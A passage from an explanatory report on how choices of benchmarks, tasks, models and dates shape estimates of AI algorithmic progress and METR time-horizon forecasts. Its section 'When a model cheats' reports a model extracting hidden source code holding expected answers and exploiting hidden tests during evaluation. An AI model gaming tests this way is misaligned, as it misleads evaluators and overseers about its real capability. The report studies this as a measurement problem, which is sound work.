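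Newer models also tend to use more compute when answering. As a check, the author compared two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better with an eleventh of the training compute, a reduction of about 46× a year. But it wrote about 60 million tokens in the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older Qwen2.5-72B, so some of the saving in training came with extra compute when answering.

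The author's overall estimate is lower than the headline, at 20× a year with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The author also forecast that by 29 September 2026, the least compute needed for a model to score 65 would be about 1.9×10^23 FLOPs, a twentieth of what DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had needed a year earlier. The first critic predicted 3×10^23 FLOPs, about a thirteenth of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's compute. These forecasts are so close that the result could hardly decide between them, and testing either requires scores from the same version of the index.

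### Comparing the estimates

The rates below differ partly because they measure different quantities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, checked its main method with direct comparisons between models, which gave a median of around 10× a year.

| Estimate | Quantity measured | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a fixed loss, averaged over published models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
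| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 compute | Saving over LSTMs from selected innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 FLOPs | The same saving for very small models | About 1.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct check | Catch-up in benchmark capability | Around 10× (2× to 400×) |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up in benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | 57×, or 44× without the two disputed models |
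| MIRI, median | The same | 16×, with or without them |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training compute for a fixed capability, including later fine-tuning | 10× (2× to 50×) |

The 2.7× and 57× estimates are compatible because only the 57× estimate includes improvements made after pretraining, such as training models to reason at length. It also includes savings from copying stronger models, which help predict how quickly a capability will spread but not the next record.

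Similar estimates don't necessarily confirm each other either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists halving times of 8 months from the pooled estimate of pretraining compute, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from the falling price of using open models. The price of using a model can fall without any change in the compute needed to train it, so the close match may be a coincidence.

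## How the choice of benchmarks and tasks changes measured capability

Several of the highest estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress come from benchmark scores, so they depend on which benchmarks the analyst chose, as well as which models. They also depend on which questions each benchmark includes and how the answers are graded.

A benchmark can distinguish models only over a limited range of capability. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model scores about 25% by guessing, and no model can score above 100%. Suppose a benchmark's scores start at zero and follow the logistic curve σ(2(C − D)), where C is a model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose also that a new model raises the best capability from 1 to 2.

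| Difficulty of the benchmark | Old record | New record | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 98% | 10 points |
| 1.5 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 2 points |

The improvement is the same in every row. An analyst who kept only the easiest or hardest benchmark would think progress had almost stopped, while one who kept only the middle benchmark would think it was very fast.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

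In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind fitted a curve of this kind to many benchmarks at once:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted the equation by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI produces its Epoch Capabilities Index by applying the same approach to regularly updated data and rescaling the results.

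The equation can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the two tests. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 2, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 73% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0.5. A later model scores 95% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is about 1.5. It scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is about 2. A new model that took only the hard benchmark and scored 73% then has a capability of about 2.5, which is 2 units above the old model.

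The predicted scores would stay the same if a constant were added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them were doubled and the slopes halved. The team therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort has 2.65. The capability of record-setting models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

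An error in a linking score also affects other models. If the middle model in the example had been trained on questions like those in the hard benchmark and scored 50% instead of 27%, that benchmark's difficulty would fall to 1.5 and the new model's capability to 2.0. That half-unit drop in capability equals about 11 months of progress. Selective reporting can have a similar effect. If developers publish only their best results on a benchmark, it looks easier than it is, and models that others tested fairly on it look weaker.

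The team dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because a single bad score matters less when many models link the benchmarks. But few models score well on the newest benchmarks. Most are on the flat, low part of the curve, where a wide range of difficulties fits about equally well, and the team thinks its difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high. Many scores also came from outside sources that used different prompts and software. When a model had results from several setups, the team kept the highest, which probably favors models that people tested often.

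### What happens when the benchmarks change

The team tested how much the trend depended on particular benchmarks by dropping some at random and refitting the equation 100 times. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the reference benchmark had very little effect on the capability estimates. Requiring less overlap between benchmarks gave similar estimates with more outliers. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the logistic curve.

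The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But randomly removing benchmarks can't reveal a bias that most of them share. The team suspects that its collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and a random subset would usually lean the same way. Benchmarks that test office work or scientific experiments might give a different rate.

The team also tested whether developers' attention to certain benchmarks had inflated the scores. It counted a benchmark as "optimized for" if at least one of eight leading developers had published a result on it. Among benchmarks from 2024 or later, it compared nine that met this definition with ten that did not. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences almost as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37. This is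 some evidence against a large effect, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest one.

A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Adding more coding benchmarks would raise Claude models' estimated capability relative to their rivals. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it nearly double the weight, because the method treats each half as a separate benchmark.

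### Seventeen tasks out of 46

Benchmark choice also affects scaling laws within one suite of models. Gadre and colleagues, whose controlled runs predicted the loss of much larger models, also tried to predict benchmark results. They assumed that the average error rate falls with the loss L as

error = ε − k · exp(−γL),

where ε is the error rate at very high loss, and k and γ set how fast it falls. To forecast the error rate of an untrained model, they first predicted its loss and then put that loss into this equation.

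Their evaluation software contained 46 tasks, but most of their models were too small to do better than chance on many of them. They kept the 17 tasks on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models had an accuracy at least 10 points above chance. The table gives the forecast errors for 6.9-billion-parameter models as a percentage of the actual error rate. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

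| Training text | Average over the 17 tasks | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 79.6% | 29.0% | 15.0% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 25.7% | 5.2% | 14.4% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 82.0% | 26.1% | 16.6% |

Averaging lets errors on different tasks cancel, so forecasting the average is much easier than forecasting one task. But averaging can't fully explain an error of 0.05%. If forecasts for single tasks were typically off by 20% and their errors were unrelated, the average over 17 tasks would still be off by about 5%, so some of the accuracy was probably luck.

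Gadre and colleagues tested their selection by changing the 10-point threshold. With all 46 tasks, the error in the forecast average was below 3%. As they raised the threshold, the error stayed below 10% even after they had removed most of the tasks, and rose sharply only at about 40 points. This is good evidence that they didn't need to pick those 17 tasks to get an accurate average. The choice of models mattered more. When they left a 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.6% for RedPajama and from 2.9% to 15.8% for RefinedWeb.

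The threshold is less strict than it looks. One of the 17 tasks, BIG-bench's Novel Concepts, has only 32 questions, so a model guessing among four options would beat chance by at least 10 points about 8% of the time. If all 24 models of the relevant size had guessed independently, the chance that at least one would pass the threshold was about 87%. HellaSwag also counts twice among the 17, once with examples in the prompt and once without.

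### How many tasks scale predictably

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined the same 46 tasks one at a time. It called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or stayed low before rising suddenly.

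The 39% figure describes these tasks and models, and it would probably change with larger models. Models in the suite scored near chance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so a flat or noisy curve there is weak evidence of how larger models would score. Scores on the tasks with sudden rises followed an S-shaped curve, the shape the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes. These scores are hard to forecast from the flat part of the curve, but they aren't irregular in the way that falling scores are.

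Lourie and colleagues also compared results from Gadre's suite with those from the DataDecide suite on ten shared tasks. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in Gadre's suite but followed a clean trend in DataDecide. The two suites used different model architectures, prompts and numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's suite but none in DataDecide, where the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Whether a task is predictable therefore depends partly on how researchers test it and which models they include.

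The relationship between loss and benchmark score also depends on the text used to measure loss. Models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve of HellaSwag score against loss when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training text looked better.

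*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't remove it. It also cites evidence that loss and capability correspond closely across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenizer if the training data stay the same. This favors using controlled suites to forecast benchmark scores from loss, since published models are rarely trained on the same data.

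### Sound measurement or selection on the outcome

Keeping only tasks that work is sometimes sound and sometimes circular. Gadre and colleagues selected tasks using the scores of small models, which an analyst would have before training the large one. Their forecast therefore applies only to tasks on which small models have already made some progress. Leaving out MMLU does not by itself bias the forecast, but it does mean the forecast doesn't cover MMLU.

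An analyst who keeps only the 18 predictable tasks and then reports how well a scaling law fits them is selecting on the outcome, because those tasks were chosen for their good fit. Suppose forecasts are off by 3% on average for the 18 tasks and by 25% for the other 28. The analyst would report an error of 3%, but the average error across all 46 tasks would be about 16%. To avoid this, the analyst can choose tasks with one set of models, measure the forecast errors with another, and report how many tasks were excluded.

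Dropping irregular tasks can also distort measurements of current capability, because if larger models really do worse on some of those tasks, removing them makes capability appear to grow faster than it did. A smooth curve makes a task useful for forecasting, but it isn't evidence that the task measures anything important.

### Hints for small models

The tasks that a threshold removes are often the ones forecasters care about most. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) keeps them by making each benchmark easier in small steps. One method gives the models the first part of a worked solution, another gives them the whole solution with some words hidden, and a third uses a stronger "teacher" model to influence each token the tested model produces.

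Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as more scale. The team therefore fitted one equation to both:

accuracy = max(F, P + (A − P) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

Here C is the logarithm of compute or model size, and H is the hint level, which is zero on the original benchmark. F is the score of models too weak to make progress, and P and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve. If a hint raises accuracy as much as ten times more compute would, the score of a model trained with 10^21 FLOPs and given that hint roughly predicts the score of a 10^22-FLOP model without it.

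On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Delphi models trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs scored close to zero. When the models were shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9×10^18 FLOPs scored above 7%. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the teacher method to only the models trained with up to 10^20 FLOPs, and predicted the 10^23-FLOP model's score without hints to within 3 points of its actual 25.9%. An ordinary fit to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10^22 FLOPs reduced the error by only one point.

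The team ran further tests on four families of publicly released models, using competition mathematics (AIME) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions. For these tests, it averaged the forecasts from the two methods that show part of a solution. The median error over all the families and benchmarks evaluated was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary fits. The difference was largest when very few models were available. An ordinary fit to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on AIME, but it scored 12%. The averaged forecast was off by 3 points.

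These tests somewhat favored hints. The main results exclude pairings of model family and benchmark in which every model scored above zero without help, which are the cases that give an ordinary fit the most information. They also exclude pairings in which every model scored zero. Hinted forecasts beat ordinary ones in 17 of 19 comparisons, but these came from only five pairings, each refitted as more models were added. The advantage is still too large to dismiss, since the ordinary fits often had almost no information about the slope.

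Hints also change what the test measures, because a model must be able to use the help. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOPs scored at most 12% even when given the whole solution except the final answer. When the team extrapolated beyond ten times the compute on Delphi, one of the two partial-solution methods gave forecasts that were much too low and the other gave forecasts that were much too high, so their average was accurate partly because the errors canceled. Noise between training runs also mattered. With the teacher method, the average error was 3.3 points when the team averaged over several random seeds, but 10.2 points with one seed per compute budget.

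For models that score near zero, the grading rule can change which model looks best. The team ranked seven models whose accuracy on HLE lay between 1.7% and 3.0%. One ranking used average accuracy, and the other used the share of questions each model solved at least once in k attempts. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 means identical order, was 0.62 with five attempts and only 0.05 with 50.

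### Private tasks and the time horizon

METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, summarizes a model's capability as a time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR estimates the horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to each model's successes on tasks of different lengths, then fits a trend to the horizons of successive models. The 170 tasks in its 2025 paper included very short tasks (SWAA), longer software tasks (HCAST), and research-engineering tasks (RE-Bench).

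Some models may have been trained on solutions to the benchmark tasks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, about 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, though it is unclear how many of the 97 tasks METR used are among them. Later models have probably been trained on more of these solutions than earlier models, which would make the trend too steep.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) reproduced METR's main projection, that AI systems could do month-long tasks before 2030 if the trend is fitted to all models, or by 2028 if it is fitted only to those from GPT-4o onwards. Refitting the trend using only the HCAST tasks that METR had never published moved these dates to mid-2039 and mid-2032.

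Megan Kinniment of METR replied that the filter had also removed every task that takes people less than a minute. Models from before 2023 then failed every remaining task, so they had no measurable horizon and dropped out of the trend, leaving about two years of data instead of six. The short tasks, called SWAA, were also private, so abstractapplic put them back, and the dates became mid-2030 and mid-2029. Most of the original delay therefore came from losing the easy tasks and the early models, not from removing tasks with public solutions.

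Her colleague Thomas Kwa, an author of the paper, ran his own version using the private tasks, SWAA and RE-Bench. His forecast date for month-long tasks was similar to the paper's, but much less certain. When he also removed SWAA and RE-Bench and used the 2024–2025 trend, the 80% interval ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. Kwa explained that using 32 tasks instead of 170 widens the error bars by a factor of about √(170/32), or 2.3, and that covering a third of the date range widens them by another factor of three, for a total of 6.9. Both factors follow from the earlier formula for the error of a slope, because fewer tasks make the points noisier and a shorter date range narrows their spread.

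The reply shows that the private tasks alone can't refute METR's trend, but they can't confirm it either, since almost any rate of progress would fit an interval of 21 years. The corrected refit still put the date for month-long tasks about half a year later when fitted to all models and two years later when fitted to recent ones. A later date is expected if public solutions had inflated the scores of later models. Settling the question would take more private tasks, including easy ones that old models can do. This would be expensive, since Kwa said METR had already spent over $150,000 timing people on its tasks.

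The choice of benchmarks also affects how well other measures agree with the time horizon. The capability scores from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicted the logarithm of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.85. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough shared models, the median R² was 0.62. The R² for SWE-bench Verified was negative, which means its scores predicted the horizons worse than guessing the average would.

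### Flawed questions

Audits in 2026 found flawed items in SWE-bench Verified and in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used data from both benchmarks. It acknowledges that such errors limit the score a model can reach, but its equation allows scores to rise to 100%.

A score ceiling below 100% makes late progress look slower than it is. Suppose correct answers are always marked wrong on 10% of a benchmark's items. A model that solves 80% of the sound items scores 72%, and a later one that solves 99% scores 89%. If an analyst converts these scores to capability with a logistic curve that ends at 100%, the measured gain is 36% of the true one. Other benchmarks in an index can partly correct this, but only if their scores still have room to rise.

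Some benchmark flaws can make better models look worse. Gadre and colleagues ran at least some of their tests with software that had wrong answers marked as correct in SIQA, a test of social reasoning. The developers later fixed the error, and Lourie and colleagues left SIQA out of their analysis. With a faulty answer key, a model's score can fall as it learns to answer correctly, so scale would appear to hurt performance on the task.

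Even a few faulty tasks matter when the required success rate is high. Errors in 2% of tasks would barely affect a 50% time horizon, but METR (2026) notes that if errors in its tasks capped scores at 98%, every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Measuring that horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

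After a benchmark is repaired, its new scores aren't directly comparable with its old ones. In the example with 10% flawed items, a model that solves 95% of the sound items would rise from 85.5% to 95% when the flawed ones were removed, although the model hadn't changed. An analyst can avoid mistaking this for progress by rescoring the old models on the repaired version. If that isn't possible, the analyst should treat the repaired version as a new benchmark and link it to the old one using models tested on both.

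Measured scores also depend on which items auditors check. If they examine only questions that models often fail, they will find correct answers that the tests reject but miss wrong answers that the tests accept. Removing only the items that reject correct answers raises scores and leaves the other errors in place. A random sample that includes questions models usually pass would show how common both errors are. A score above the known ceiling is a warning sign, because the model must have given the expected wrong answer to some flawed items, perhaps after seeing it in training.

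## How the choice of models and dates changes a capability forecast

Even when the tasks stay the same, a forecast depends on which models and dates go into the trend. For example, METR's single dataset of time horizons gives three very different rates of progress, depending on the selection.

### Three start dates

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It then fitted an exponential trend to the 50% time horizon. The table gives the doubling times in days, with confidence intervals where METR reported them.

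| Models in the fit | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

A doubling time of 196.5 days means the horizon grows 3.6-fold a year, while 88.6 days means 17-fold. The 196.5-day figure also mixes the two task suites, because METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and used their estimates from the old one.

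Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, would take 3.8 doublings (log₂(167/12)).

| Doubling time | Arrival of a 167-hour horizon | Horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | January 2027 | about 2,700 hours |
| 130.8 days | June 2027 | about 475 hours |
| 196.5 days | February 2028 | about 140 hours |

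The arrival dates span 13 months, and the horizons at the end of 2027 differ by a factor of 20. An error in the starting level changes the forecast less. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 6 or 24 hours, each arrival date would move by one doubling time, or three to six and a half months.

The start date matters so much partly because horizons hardly grew during 2023. On the new suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November version has one of 3.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released two years after that, has a horizon of 320 minutes. A line from the March version to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 151 days, while a line from the November version gives 116 days because it leaves out eight months with almost no progress. An analyst who picks the start date after looking at the graph can therefore make progress look faster or slower.

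Readers often see a doubling rate without its start date. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months.

### The correction of March 2026

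The 12-hour value and the doubling times above don't quite belong together, because METR corrected its method after calculating the doubling times and before arriving at the 12 hours. For each model, it fits the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure also contained a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too shallow.

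A shallow curve inflates the horizons of strong models. These models succeed on most of the suite, which has no tasks over 30 hours, so the data only weakly constrain where their success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a curve passes through 80% success at one hour. It falls to 50% at 4 hours if β = 1 and at 5.7 hours if β = 0.8. METR reports in its March 2026 account of the mistake that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

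The error grew with capability, so it made the trend slightly too steep. Cutting the newest model's time horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, out of about 6.5 since GPT-4, so it would lengthen the doubling time by about 5%. Newer models seem to have offset this. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results file up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. At these rates, the trend reaches a 167-hour horizon in January 2028 and June 2027 respectively, within about a month of the dates in the table.

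Other choices in the curve fit affect Opus 4.6's estimated horizon more than the correction did. When METR replaced the model's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change can only improve its record. The horizon fell because the curve no longer had to be shallow to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the tasks with public solutions reduced the horizon to about 7 hours.

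The human completion times are also uncertain. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, and METR relies on estimates for the rest. The longest estimates are likely to be the furthest above the true times, which inflates the horizons of models that can do those tasks. A rough adjustment for such errors lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7.6 hours but had little effect on models before Opus 4.5. METR considers the size of the adjustment very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, the recent trend is somewhat too steep because the errors inflate the newest models' horizons most.

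### When a model cheats

How a few runs are treated can matter as much as the start date. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column of the table extends each result from late June 2026, assuming the horizon doubles every 130.8 days.

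| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Arrival of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | November 2027 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | December 2026 |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | Already passed |

The lowest and highest values differ by more than 4.5 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at this rate. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

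Each way of handling runs where the model cheated can bias the result. Counting them as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for finding the answer rather than solving the task. Discarding them can overstate its ability, because a model probably cheats more on tasks it can't otherwise solve, so many of the discarded runs would have been failures. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

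METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. This is reasonable for judging the risk from one model, but an analyst who uses the trend to decide which value is plausible can't then treat that value as independent evidence for the trend.

More capable models may also be missing from the data. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its results page, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January 2026 suite. As of the page's latest listed update, in May 2026, the recent models without a horizon include Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR has limited capacity and publishes only estimates it is confident in, which is sensible for individual models. But if the strongest models are the hardest to measure, leaving them out will flatten the trend even when progress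 continues at the same pace.

### Record-setters or every model

METR and Epoch AI usually fit their trends to record-setting models, which scored higher than every earlier release. This suits a forecast of the best available system. A fit to all models also includes small, cheap and outdated ones, so its slope can fall just because developers start releasing more small models. Under the standard treatment, GPT-5.6 Sol scores just below Opus 4.6, so a fit to record-setters would exclude it. Under the other two treatments, it would set a record, and its position at the end of the series would give it a strong influence on the slope.

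One early outlier can distort a fit of record-setters more than a fit of all models. Suppose six models appear four months apart, with true horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, but the first is measured at 4 minutes because of a lucky test result. The next two models no longer count as records because neither exceeds 4 minutes, so the record-only fit excludes two correct measurements and includes the wrong one. The true doubling time is 4 months, but a fit to all six models gives 5.6 months and a fit to the four apparent record-setters gives 7 months.

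A bootstrap can reveal this problem. METR resamples its task families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts at each task, and calculates a new horizon each time. An analyst can extend this to the trend by choosing the record-setters again in every resample. The lucky model will set a record in only some resamples, and the spread of slopes will show how much the trend depends on it. However, the bootstrap can't detect an error present in every resample, such as a rule that counts cheating as success. It also keeps the list of tested models fixed, so the analyst should separately remove one model at a time and refit.

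The intervals for individual models' horizons are wide. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's measurements therefore show the trend over several years but not over shorter periods. For example, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the author considers Sonnet obviously more capable. The wide intervals are a good reason not to read much into one new point, but comparisons between models are more certain than the overlap suggests, because all the models attempt the same tasks and an easy set raises all their horizons together. When METR compared two versions of its testing software task by task, it found statistically significant differences for GPT-4o and o3, even though each model's two horizons were well within each other's intervals.

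Including unreleased models can also change the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because METR included new models that Anthropic has not released.

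The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. Including the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend. The estimated speed-up also depends on the earlier period used for comparison, and METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the one METR used, the speed-up would be 1.6 times instead of 1.9.

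The figure also covers only one developer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with its rivals. Someone forecasting the best model from any developer therefore shouldn't simply multiply the old industry trend by 1.9.

### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the rate of progress in four metrics. These were the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. The baseline was a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. For METR's horizons, a straight line on the log scale means exponential growth.

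Epoch AI compared the baseline with seven other curves, ranging from a line with one possible break to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It tested each curve by held-out extrapolation, fitting it to the earliest models, predicting the scores over the next six months, then adding one observation and repeating the process.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up relative to the straight line on every metric except WeirdML. Across the other three metrics, the best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML, but that index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a moderate change probably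 wouldn't be detectable.

Epoch AI also checked whether the best curve depended on a few observations. It removed observations one at a time, or in blocks of 10% for daily data, and kept any other curve that outperformed the original best in at least 5% of these trials. For each metric, several other accelerating curves met this threshold. The analysis therefore supports an increase in pace but can't establish how fast progress is now, or whether it is still accelerating. Growth settles at a new steady rate with two straight lines but keeps speeding up with a quadratic curve.

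The conclusions held for record-setting models, for the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and for two series of daily values. One of those series interpolates between successive records, so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress. However, the three metrics that accelerated aren't independent, because they cover many of the same models, and the general and mathematics indices share some benchmarks.

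They also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. In November 2026, METR released a new set of results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents them as evidence about AI research. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. An acceleration measured on coding tasks is therefore weak evidence about tasks that require judgment.

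### Curves that agree about the past

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzed the individual task results with a model that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each AI system's ability. It tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. All four fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts of when AI systems would reach a 125-year horizon, a threshold taken from a well-known forecast of automated coding.

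| Growth curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

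The post's doubling time of 4.3 months is almost the same as METR's since 2023, but its dates are later than those based on 167 hours. The post seems to count a month as about 730 hours, which would take another two doublings to reach.

The evidence that the four curves fit equally well is weaker than it sounds. If the post's score measures how well each model predicts one omitted task result from all the others, the AI system's remaining results already determine its ability quite closely, so the growth curve hardly affects the prediction. Omitting the latest systems altogether, as Epoch AI did, is a stricter test, though it also did not rule out several accelerating curves.

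Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that most of the alternatives would probably fit the earlier years poorly. He expected the exponential and a slightly faster power law to fit the whole period best. The author then refitted the curves to all the models, and again they scored about equally well. But the early models produced a visible kink that none of the smooth curves followed well.

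A later refit added uncertainty in the human completion times and allowed one break in the line. It placed the break in early 2024, after which the slope was more than seven times as steep. The broken line received 64% of the weight in a comparison with the straight one, only a slight preference. Both this refit and Epoch AI's analysis place a change of pace in 2024, but they use largely the same METR data.

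Part of the apparent change could come from the way METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

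Models crossed this easy range in 2024, when the steepest trend begins. On METR's new suite, the horizon rose 12-fold from GPT-4o (5 minutes, May 2024) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025), doubling every 80 days. It rose another 12-fold from there to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 97 days. The easy range may have exaggerated the growth in 2024, but it can't explain the pace afterwards, because the second rise took only two months longer and covered tasks whose difficulty does increase with length. Both doubling times are rough, since each is based on only two models.

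The post also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hardest ones pull down the average success rate. Kwa and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR's curves already reflect much of this variation, since each one is fitted to all tasks of a given length. The author withdrew the claim that METR's figures describe only tasks of typical difficulty, but the two sides did not agree on the right 80% values. The post says the choice of values changes forecasts by at most about a year, but its table shows the one-month date under exponential growth moving from February 2029 to October 2030.

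### Testing old forecasts

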